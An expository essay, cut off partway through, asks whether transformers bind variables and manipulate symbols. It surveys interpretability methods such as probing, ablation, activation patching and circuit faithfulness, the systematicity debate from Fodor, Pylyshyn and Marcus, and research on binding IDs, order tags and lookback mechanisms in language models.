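# Can interpretability show whether transformers bind variables and manipulate symbols?

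## Variables, transformers and the tools for looking inside them

Take a program of two lines, and ask for the value of q:

```
b = 8
q = b
```

Variable binding means linking a variable to its current value so that a later step can look the value up. Dereferencing means going from a variable to the value it holds, through other variables if necessary. A computer does both with addressable memory, in which each variable has an address, a numbered place in memory. Given the lines `b = 8` and `q = b`, it writes 8 at b's address, then copies that value to q's address. To report q, it reads q's address and finds 8. None of these steps depends on the number being 8 or on the names being b and q. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, point out that keeping the machinery separate from the values lets one general procedure run on any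 input.

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude also get this question right, but it is not yet known whether they do anything similar. They are transformers, neural networks that learn from examples to predict the next piece of a text, and nobody builds a table of variables into them. Right answers are not enough to tell, because a model that merely repeated the only number in the text would also answer 8. That rule is a heuristic, meaning that it gives the right answer on many inputs without carrying out the general procedure. It fails on a longer program with several numbers, but other heuristics may still work, such as "give the number on the first line", which does well when answers tend to be near the top. (The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained went through a stage of roughly this kind.) Researchers can write harder programs to rule out such heuristics, or they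 can trace how the 8 moves through the model. The second approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. In the program above, every letter, digit, equals sign and line break can be a separate token. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 512 numbers in Wu and colleagues' transformer and up to tens of thousands in large models. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in Wu and colleagues' small model and 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. It uses the resulting vector at the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The token with the highest logit is the most likely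 continuation.

Training fixes the network's weights, which are then the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Since b may be 8 in one program and 3 in the next, if a transformer binds b to its value, the binding must be in its activations rather than in its weights.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, first through attention heads and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

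vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, and layers only add to it, so whatever one layer writes stays until another layer cancels it. The stream's vector at each token has hundreds of dimensions, so it can hold several items at once in different subspaces (sets of directions). For example, the vector at the token 8 could hold both "this is an 8" and "this belongs to b".

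An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Heads are the only components that carry anything from token to token. Each head has learned matrices that turn the residual stream at a position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including its own, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing. The sum is large when query and key match. The softmax function then turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1:

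A(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d )

Here d is the dimension of the key vector. The head sums the values v(j) using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position *i*. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable.

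*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". In an early layer, one head adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, so the representation of "Sally" includes the fact that it follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer has a query that matches this information, and it copies "Sally" forward as the prediction. Researchers call the later head an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because the later head needs the information that the earlier one adds.

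The same two steps could work for the program. An early head could copy the name b onto the token 8. On the second line, the query from the token b would match that copied name, and a later head would bring the 8 across. This is much like reading from memory, with the key as the address and the value as the content, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, regard transformers as implementing the memory addressing of symbolic computing. However, a residual stream holds many items on top of each other, while a memory register holds one, and a head usually blends several positions instead of selecting exactly one. The architecture only makes such a mechanism possible, and whether training produces it is an empirical question.

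The MLP in each layer works on every token position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. This lets it combine information that the heads have moved to that position. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head moves "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to one position, and an MLP can then turn them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. If the program had a third line, c = q + 1, the MLPs might well do the addition.

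### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict specific information from activations. To look for the 8, a researcher runs the model on thousands of two-line programs with different digits and records the residual stream at the b of the second line, in some middle layer. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the digit from most of these vectors and tests it on the rest. If the classifier is right far more often than one time in ten, the digit can be read from the residual stream at that position and layer.

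A good score does not show that the model uses the digit. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its accuracy does not show whether the property affects the model's own predictions. A layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where one linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models.

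A probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. If the vector on the second line carries a mixture of all the earlier names and digits, a powerful enough classifier could learn to dereference b on its own. Belinkov reports a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who trained the same probe again on random labels, which it can predict only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

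To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model. One method is ablation, which removes part of the model's computation. For example, a researcher sets the output of one attention head to zero, or to its average over many programs, and checks whether the model still answers 8. If it does not, the head mattered. Researchers can also remove only what a probe has found, by deleting from the vector the direction along which the probe reads the digit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this amnesic probing. A drop in performance shows that the model was using the information, but the absence of a drop is inconclusive, because a second copy elsewhere may have filled the gap.

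Ablating a head removes everything it carries, so the result doesn't show whether the head matters because it carries the 8 or because it carries the fact that the text is a program. Activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations with those from another input, is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer gives a map of where the model handles the landmark. The map leaves out whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the kind of question. Patching from an Italian version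 of the Colosseum prompt would trace the language instead.

For the program `b = 8, q = b`, the natural counterfactual input is `b = 3, q = b`. If patching one position in one layer changes the answer from 8 to 3, the activations there carry the value on its way to the output. Wu and colleagues used this method on programs such as `b = 8, q = b, z = q`, changing only the number at the root of the chain. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer switches to the predicted one.

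With a well-chosen counterfactual, patching can also show how the model represents the information. Suppose the original program is `a = 3, b = 8, q = b` and the counterfactual is `a = 5, b = 6, q = a`. The researcher patches only the last token of the third line.

| Answer for q after the patch | What the patched activations carried |
|---|---|
| 5 | the value itself, already looked up |
| 3 | the name a, which later layers then looked up in the original program |
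| 8 | nothing on which the answer depends at that layer |

A probe could not separate these cases so cleanly, since both the name and the value may be readable from the same vector.

The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two tests. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the activations it replaces are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the 8 to the end, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

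### Circuits and faithfulness

Repeating experiments of this kind over many components leads to a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the components of LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, that retrieve the values of variables in several arithmetic tasks. They narrowed these to nine of about 1,600 attention heads, plus one MLP.

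The usual measure of such a claim is faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behaviour is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a measure of performance averaged over many inputs, and m(nothing) is its value when every component is ablated. Let m be the logit of the right digit minus the logit of a wrong one. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 3/4. Real scores vary widely. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which deals with sentences whose opening words invite a misreading, one circuit scored 0.20 and another 3.48. The second circuit, on its own, favoured one continuation over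 the other more than three times as strongly as the whole model did, so a score above 1 is no mark of extra quality.

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do alone. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that it does not show how much the intact model depends on that circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. Researchers therefore also ablate the circuit itself and check whether the behaviour collapses. Circuits seldom do well on every measure, and Barez and colleagues put the share of behaviour that a circuit typically explains at 60–80%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

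### How the question arose

The dispute over whether neural networks can handle structure is older than transformers. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that learned English past tenses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they claimed that it went through the same stages as children, who say "went", then "goed", then "went" again, even though it had no separate rules and stored all its information superimposed in its weights. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that this picture of language was far too simple, and that an unnatural mix of regular and irregular verbs in the training data had produced the stages. In the same year Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued more generally that networks either fail to combine ideas systematically or succeed only by implementing a symbolic system. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) retraces this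 dilemma. Around 2000 the psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar argument about variables.

Much of this argument was about behaviour and what networks could do in principle, though a few people did look inside the networks. Jeffrey Elman, for example, analysed the activations of small networks he had trained on sentences and found that nouns and verbs formed separate clusters. Systematic inspection came much later, with the spread of probes from about 2016 and work on circuits from 2020. By then, the familiar behavioural evidence was becoming less convincing. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks now produce the kinds of behaviour that once counted as evidence for symbols in the human mind. The case for symbols therefore needs new evidence, which could come from more diagnostic behavioural tasks or from a deeper understanding of how networks produce the behaviour. They expect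 networks to fall somewhere between implementing a traditional symbolic system and working so differently that it makes no sense to describe them in terms of symbols. They add that better tools will not be enough, because someone also has to work out when one kind of system counts as implementing another. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), however, maintains that the old objection holds.

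## What counts as manipulating symbols

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this property systematicity and built their case against neural networks on it. They argued that nobody knows their native language the way someone might learn a language from an enormous phrase book. Because each entry in a phrase book stands alone, a learner could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

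### From systematicity to symbols

Their explanation is that the two sentences have the same parts. If each word contributes the same meaning wherever it appears, anyone who understands one sentence knows enough to understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this to thought. A person who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the internal representations of these thoughts must share parts too. An older argument assumed that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. The argument from systematicity doesn't need that idealisation, which opponents could reject.

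To show what networks lack, they compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The one they call Classical writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The same rule lets it infer "(A or B or C)" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. Inferring C from "C and D" requires a separate pair of connected nodes. Such a network may happen to have all the right connections, but nothing in its design explains why a network that can make one inference should also be able to make the other.

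A Classical system has representations with parts, and its operations respond to how those parts are arranged. It does not need explicit rules, and its whole program can be wired in as long as the data it works on are structured symbols. Researchers therefore don't need to find an instruction like "look up b" written in a transformer's weights, provided its activations have this structure.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) sort the replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn over the following 35 years into two groups. Some critics argued that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and others that networks with more sophisticated architectures are more systematic. Even where the second reply is right, it doesn't establish whether those networks achieve this by implementing a Classical system.

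### Operations over variables

Gary Marcus turned the complaint into something easier to test. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), has a small puzzle with four examples and a question:

```
1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110
0000 → 0000
1111 → ?
```

The people Marcus asked answered 1111. The answer 1110 fits the examples just as well, since every output so far ends in 0, and it is what a small network generally gave after training on inputs that end in 0. The cause lies in backpropagation, the usual training method, which adjusts each connection by

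change in weight = learning rate × error at the receiving node × activation of the sending node

The last input node was 0 in every training example, so the connections leaving it never changed. Training also pushed the last output node towards 0 every time, and nothing the network learned about copying the other digits carried over to it. Marcus trained another network to invert the digits of all 16 possible inputs, including those ending in 1, but to copy only the inputs ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111.

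Marcus chose copying because it is a one-to-one function. Each new input requires a new output, so stored answers do not help. A system that copies freely must be applying an operation to a variable, whatever the variable's value. Marcus thinks people do this from early in life. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable sequences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then sequences of entirely new syllables. The infants attended longer when the new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when they kept it ("wo fe wo"). *Systematicity* reports a similar contrast, in which human subjects generalised purely by structure and two common types of network did so less. But people do not generalise everything so freely. When experimenters secretly distorted the feedback on a pointing task at one or two locations, subjects adjusted most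 near those locations and much less further away.

Marcus's list of requirements is longer than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. A system must keep variables distinct from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply operations to arbitrary instances, and extract such relations from examples. The last requirement concerns learning, and a system could manipulate symbols without meeting it. An essay in Noema, replying to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and his co-author Jacob Browning, distinguishes how a system came about from how it now operates. By that distinction, a transformer that learned to manipulate symbols would still be manipulating them.

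Marcus held that some neural networks implement algebraic rules. His example is a network with one input node, one output node and a connection of weight 1, which copies any number. His negative result covers networks that spread a variable over several nodes and learn by backpropagation or similar methods. It does not carry over directly to transformers, because an attention head applies the same matrices at every token position, so what it learns about copying at one position is available at the others. A token that never occurred in training would still be a problem, since its vector would be untrained.

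### Five tests

Both texts are about human minds, and neither gives a checklist for trained networks. Their criteria still imply five tests, which small programs can illustrate.

| Test | Example | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| The operation works whatever the value | `b = 8, q = b` becomes `b = 3, q = b` | q changes from 8 to 3 |
| Renaming variables changes nothing | `b = 8, q = b` becomes `k = 8, w = k` | w is 8, as q was |
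| A new value replaces the old one | `b = 8, b = 3, q = b` | q is 3 |
| Results feed further operations | `b = 8, q = b, z = q + 1` | z is 9 |
| The output depends causally on the representation | `b = 8, c = 5, q = b`, with the internal record of b changed to 3 before q reads it | q is 3, and c is still 5 |

Marcus's central demand is that an operation work for any value. Systematicity applies this demand to positions, so John and the girl can each fill either role. A test is informative when it uses values that the model has seen elsewhere but never in the tested position, like the final 1 in Marcus's puzzle. With only ten digits, a model may have seen every value in every position, so passing would be weak evidence that it manipulates symbols.

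Renaming tests the variable instead of the value. In a program, all that matters about a name is which other names it matches, so renaming variables should not change the answer as long as different variables still have different names. Renaming b to c in a program that already has a c may correctly change the answer. The test is less clear in ordinary text, because a name such as "Mary" or "total" carries information that a reader may legitimately use.

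Replacing a variable's old value depends more on memory than on symbol manipulation. The machine that writes A from "A and B" never overwrites anything, and x usually keeps its value throughout an algebra problem. But Marcus suspects that human thought relies on registers, which hold a value until a new one arrives. He borrows an example from Ray Jackendoff and Maja Mataric about a driver who usually parks in lot L but today used lot E. In the evening, an inattentive driver may walk to lot L, but one who stops to think goes to lot E, relying on one recent experience over hundreds of earlier ones. A model that cannot replace old values may still manipulate symbols, but it lacks the updatable variables of a programming language.

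The Classical machine can also apply an operation to the result of an earlier one. It derives "A and B" from "(A and B) and C", and since this result again has the form "P and Q", it can apply the same rule to derive A. This works only if one operation leaves its result in a format that the next can use. Wu and colleagues' programs test for this with chains of up to four assignments.

Only the causal test requires looking inside the model. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that symbols must cause behaviour, so a system that contains symbolic expressions but runs the same whatever their structure is not Classical. The test therefore calls for activation patching rather than a probe. The example includes the value of c as a control, because if it changed as well, the intervention might just have disturbed the model. Researchers disagree about how much even a clean result proves.

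### Hard cases

A perfect score does not prove that a machine manipulates symbols, because the machine could store the answer to every possible program. For programs like `b = 8, q = b`, with two different letters and one digit, it would need 26 × 25 × 10 = 6,500 entries. It would answer them all correctly, with any digit and under any renaming, and if the list included longer programs, it would also handle overwriting and chains. Yet nothing in the machine stands for the value of b. Changing the entry for `b = 8, q = b` changes one answer and leaves the entry for `b = 8, z = b` as it was. Marcus excludes such tables because they list facts about particular instances, while a rule is open-ended.

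In practice, a complete lookup table would often be too large for a model to store. There are about 10³⁶ possible programs of just sixteen lines that each assign a digit to a different letter. Wu and colleagues' transformer has 37.8 million weights and saw 450,000 programs in training, yet it answered over 99.9% of unseen ones correctly, so it cannot have been relying on a list of whole programs. Heuristics are far more compact, so size alone does not rule them out. A table can also be a harmless part of a general procedure. People who add long numbers column by column use a memorised table of single-digit sums, and the procedure still works on numbers they have never seen.

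A calculator with an eight-digit display fails on 99,999,999 + 1, so its addition does not strictly work for every value. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, discusses a program that can represent numbers only up to 2⁶⁴ and therefore cannot copy 2⁶⁴ + 1. Every finite system has some such limit, people included, so he concludes that limits of this kind cannot decide between theories. Errors therefore do not rule out symbols, but their pattern can be evidence. The calculator's errors begin where its storage ends, regardless of which sums it has done before, and more storage would remove them without any change to the procedure. The network that answered 1110 had room to represent 1111, but it failed on an input outside the range of examples it was trained on.

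A causal test needs both common and rare inputs, because a system may handle them differently. An interpreter, a program that executes other programs line by line, might store the answers to the thousand most common programs and execute only the rest. Its answers would all be correct, but overwriting the memory cell for the variable b would have its full effect on the programs it executes and none on the stored ones, because looking up an answer never reads that cell. Testing only one kind of program would therefore give a misleading picture of the whole system. English past tenses may work similarly, if speakers retrieve "went" from memory but form "wugged" from the invented verb "wug" by rule. Wu and colleagues' transformer also ended up with roughly this arrangement, in which a general mechanism overrides an early shortcut only where necessary.

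Suppose a person listening to a list of assignments loses track after seven. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute such failures to limited memory and attention, because people do better with more time, more motivation or pencil and paper, none of which teaches them the task. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had instead doubted that unlimited nesting is essential to human thought, because people can barely follow sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people have no trouble with other nested sentences, like the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. Some proposed symbolic mechanisms would even produce a small limit. In one that Marcus describes, neurons for a variable and its value fire in the same rhythm, and the usual estimate is that a brain could keep fewer than ten such rhythms apart.

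This defence is easy to abuse, because a memory limit can excuse almost any failure. If a memory limit is the real cause, failures should depend on the number of items and very little on whether the variables have familiar names. They should also become less common when the system can use an external record. A language model can keep such a record by writing intermediate values into its own output, called a chain of thought. Success with a chain of thought shows that the model can work with a written record, but not that it binds variables in its activations.

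### Three positions

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince named two of the classic positions. One of them, eliminative connectionism, holds that networks make symbols unnecessary. Rumelhart and McClelland took this view of the past tense, accepting "rule" only as a description of the language. Speakers can then conform to a rule without applying it, somewhat as a planet's orbit conforms to an equation that the planet doesn't solve. If this view is right about transformers, researchers who look inside them should find no states that function as variables.

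Implementational connectionism is the view that networks succeed by implementing symbols. Marcus defends it for cases where people generalise freely. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept it as the one sound role for networks, and point out that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also physically a network of threshold-like elements. David Touretzky built a network that implements data structures from the programming language LISP. But a network can implement symbols without copying an existing machine. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes whether a model implements any symbolic system from whether it implements one that somebody already had in mind, and reads Fodor and Pylyshyn as taking a position only on the first question.

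On the remaining view, networks approximate symbols. A symbolic description of what happens inside a network is nearly right, but only a description in terms of vectors is exact. Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 proposed a way to encode symbolic structures in vectors, has long worked between the two camps. He is also a co-author of *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which reports that explicitly symbolic equations can closely approximate the vectors of many networks. The paper describes those networks as implicitly realising symbolic structure, which is close to saying that they implement it.

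The border between approximating symbol manipulation and implementing it is not sharp. A digital computer runs on voltages that only approximate 0 and 1, but its circuits restore them at every step, so small deviations do not affect the answer. If a network only approximates symbols, some deviations will affect the answer, and they will depend on content, such as which name fills which role. By that standard, people may also only approximate symbol manipulation. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* notes that human inferences are highly sensitive to content, which counts against the assumption that roles and fillers are independent.

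### Whither symbols

Griffiths and colleagues want to keep symbols but move them to another level of explanation. They use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels: the computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. Logic can define the right answer at the computational level even if nobody reaches that answer by applying rules of inference. On this account, psychologists who saw people behave logically were too quick to conclude that people's minds contained symbols.

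Their main evidence is that networks, judged by the same standards as people, can now combine familiar elements in new ways, produce and understand an open-ended range of sentences, and learn from few examples. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data, and models generally follow the rules of grammar when they produce new text. Networks learn better from few examples after meta-learning, in which they train on a long series of small learning problems and so get practice at generalising. Networks trained this way also match people's mixture of systematic and unsystematic answers better than purely symbolic models do. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* discusses more recent behavioural evidence, a language model's discovery of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which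 had been an open problem in algebra for almost 90 years.

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge large differences between language models and people. Language models train on trillions of words, while a human learner needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models restricted to that amount are much less impressive. A misspelling or a change of tone can still lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. The networks also learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all products of symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues take this as a reason to keep symbols at the computational level, since those systems define what the networks are learning to approximate.

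Griffiths and colleagues' argument has a gap where it moves from networks back to people. Finding the same behaviour in networks undermines the case for symbols in the human mind only if the networks are not running symbolic algorithms themselves. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a network that has become systematic has probably become an implementation of a symbolic system, in which case the old behavioural evidence was sound. Griffiths and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they ask for a deeper look inside networks, which could find such an implementation.

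## How models bind a thing to its attribute

A language model that reads "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." should answer Bangkok when asked which city Bob lives in. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only this text pairs Bob with Thailand. The model's activations must therefore somehow encode that Bob goes with Thailand and Alice with France.

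Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model tags both members of a pair. The activations at "Alice" and "France" carry one tag, called a binding ID, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

### Binding IDs

In its simplest form the proposal is a sum of two vectors:

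activation at an attribute = f(attribute) + b(k)

Here k is the index of the pair, which is 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The vector f(Thailand) doesn't depend on who lives there, and b(1) doesn't depend on the country. Activations at the names have the same form, with their own functions in place of f and b.

One prediction is factorizability. If the activation at "France" holds only the country and the tag, a researcher should be able to swap the country without changing anything else. For example, if another passage begins by saying that Carol lives in the capital of Italy, patching the activation at "Italy" over the one at "France" should change the model's answer for Alice to Rome and leave its answer for Bob as Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt ran tests of this kind on Meta's LLaMA-30b, and the results matched the prediction. When they also replaced the name, the model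 gave the right city for the new person. For the person who was no longer there, it spread its probability about evenly over the candidates.

The other prediction is position independence, since the formula has no term for a word's position in the text. This is easy to test in LLaMA models because they use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position but doesn't alter the residual stream. A researcher can therefore change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had swapped positions, and the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, a country that appeared later became slightly more likely, whichever person the question was about. They treated this as a general bias towards recent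 words and corrected for it when they measured accuracy.

The most direct test is to swap the tags. Nobody can read b(0) or b(1) off the activations, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many passages and subtracted the average at the first. The parts that represent the countries cancel out, leaving b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" gives each country the other's tag, so the model should now answer that Alice is in Bangkok and Bob is in Paris. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the text.

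| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| those of the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| those of the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With only two pairs, an intervention that merely steered the model away from its original answer would also produce the zeros, but not the last row, where a second intervention undoes the first. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

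The tags transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took passages with three name-country pairs and replaced their tags with ones estimated on other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. Tags from passages about people's favourite foods gave 0.80, compared with 0.88 for tags from the original task. Tags from sentences that list all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, so a name and its attribute need not be side by side. Replacing the tags worked better in larger models, both in the LLaMA family and in Pythia, a family of open models.

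In a harder version, the prompt adds that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and the model has to name the colour Elizabeth likes. To do this, it has to go from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. LLaMA-65b got 73% right on questions about the first person. Swapping one set of tags cut this to about 25%, and swapping both sets brought it back to 71%. The later steps of inference therefore use whatever binding the tags specify.

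Models can also bind without tags. Feng and Steinhardt gave another model, tulu-13b, a multiple-choice task in which the options, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", came before the question. The activations at the end of each option held the letter and its label together, with no separate tag. They call this direct binding.

### Tags that record order

In these passages k is also the order in which the pairs appear, so the tag could simply mean "first" or "second". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested this on lists of seven items, such as one that puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H, and so on. They took the activations at the box names in the questions and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the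 boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced them.

Dai and colleagues then asked the model what Box Z contains and pushed the activation at "Z" along this direction. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". After three steps it answered "map" again, though the next item was a coat, and after four it answered "string", the item in the fifth box. They attribute the repeats and omissions to the direction being continuous. Each item occupies a stretch of it, so a step of fixed size may stay within one stretch or jump over another.

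The model seems to number things as they come up, whether or not anything relates them, and to use the numbers for binding when a question requires it. Filler words at the start of the text shifted every later token but had almost no effect on where a box fell along the direction, so this order is not the same as token position. The coffee and Box Z also carried matching order information when the text only said that they were scattered around, so the order does not record the relation between a box and its contents.

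That can be consistent with position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had computed them. If the activation at "Thailand" already includes "second", moving it to the front doesn't change that.

Later work shows that the model counts facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, compared the activations after questions about such a person with the typical activations for a second fact and for a third name. In three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the activations after these questions were closer to those for the second fact in at least 96% of cases. When a text gives several attributes for each person, one number is not enough to identify an attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026),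 in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that say where each of several people was born and where they now live. The activations roughly formed a grid, with the number of the person along one direction and the number of the relation along the other. Shifting an activation by one step in the relation direction made the model favour the answer for the next relation. Relations with similar meanings lay closer together on the grid, so the positions did not depend on counting alone.

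Zhou also tested whether a vector learned from some lists works on others. The vector that shifts a model's activations from a question about the first fact to one about the second, averaged over many lists, should select the second fact in a new list. In lists of four facts, such vectors selected the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama, while random vectors almost never did. The vectors carry no names or foods from the new list, so this is good evidence of an abstract address. In Llama, however, the averaged vectors failed in most cases. Using the new list's own activations instead succeeded in 92% of cases, so the test method does not explain those failures.

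### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how order information leads to an answer. The model reads a story with two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds.

Researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. The copy at an earlier token serves as an address, and the copy at a later token as a pointer. A payload, the information the model will need, sits next to the address. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. When the two match, the head copies the payload to the later token.

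Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks. The last token of the prompt receives the numbers of Carla and her cup. The activations at "coffee" also contain copies of these numbers, so the last token can look back there and retrieve the drink's number, "second". It then looks back again, using "second" as a pointer, and retrieves the word "coffee".

To detect the pointer before the model uses it to retrieve a word, Prakash and colleagues wrote a counterfactual story in which Carla comes first and has tea, so the right answer is the first drink. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they patched the activations at this story's last token into the original story, one layer at a time. From layer 56 on, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the activations held the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories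 and does not appear in the counterfactual. The patch must have carried a pointer to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the original story.

The result held across 80 stories, and Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models. This is what one would expect of dereferencing, in which the address comes first and the value later. The model also seems to leave the value at its source until a question requires it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave models texts in which two things each had a colour. At the token for one thing, the other thing's colour could be read almost as well as that thing's own, and the small difference disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. Models could still use such bindings, so a probe on a single token may miss a binding that the model can retrieve.

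 *One mechanism for many mental spaces* calls such a binding "retrieval-shaped", in contrast to a value that sits in a slot of its own.

With two characters and two drinks, the model only has to tell "first" from "second". Longer lists ask much more of an order tag.

### Three mechanisms at once

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They distinguish three ways in which a model could find out what Tim loves:

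- The positional mechanism works out that the question is about the fourth group and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism keeps the name "Tim" and retrieves whatever stands in the group with that name.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

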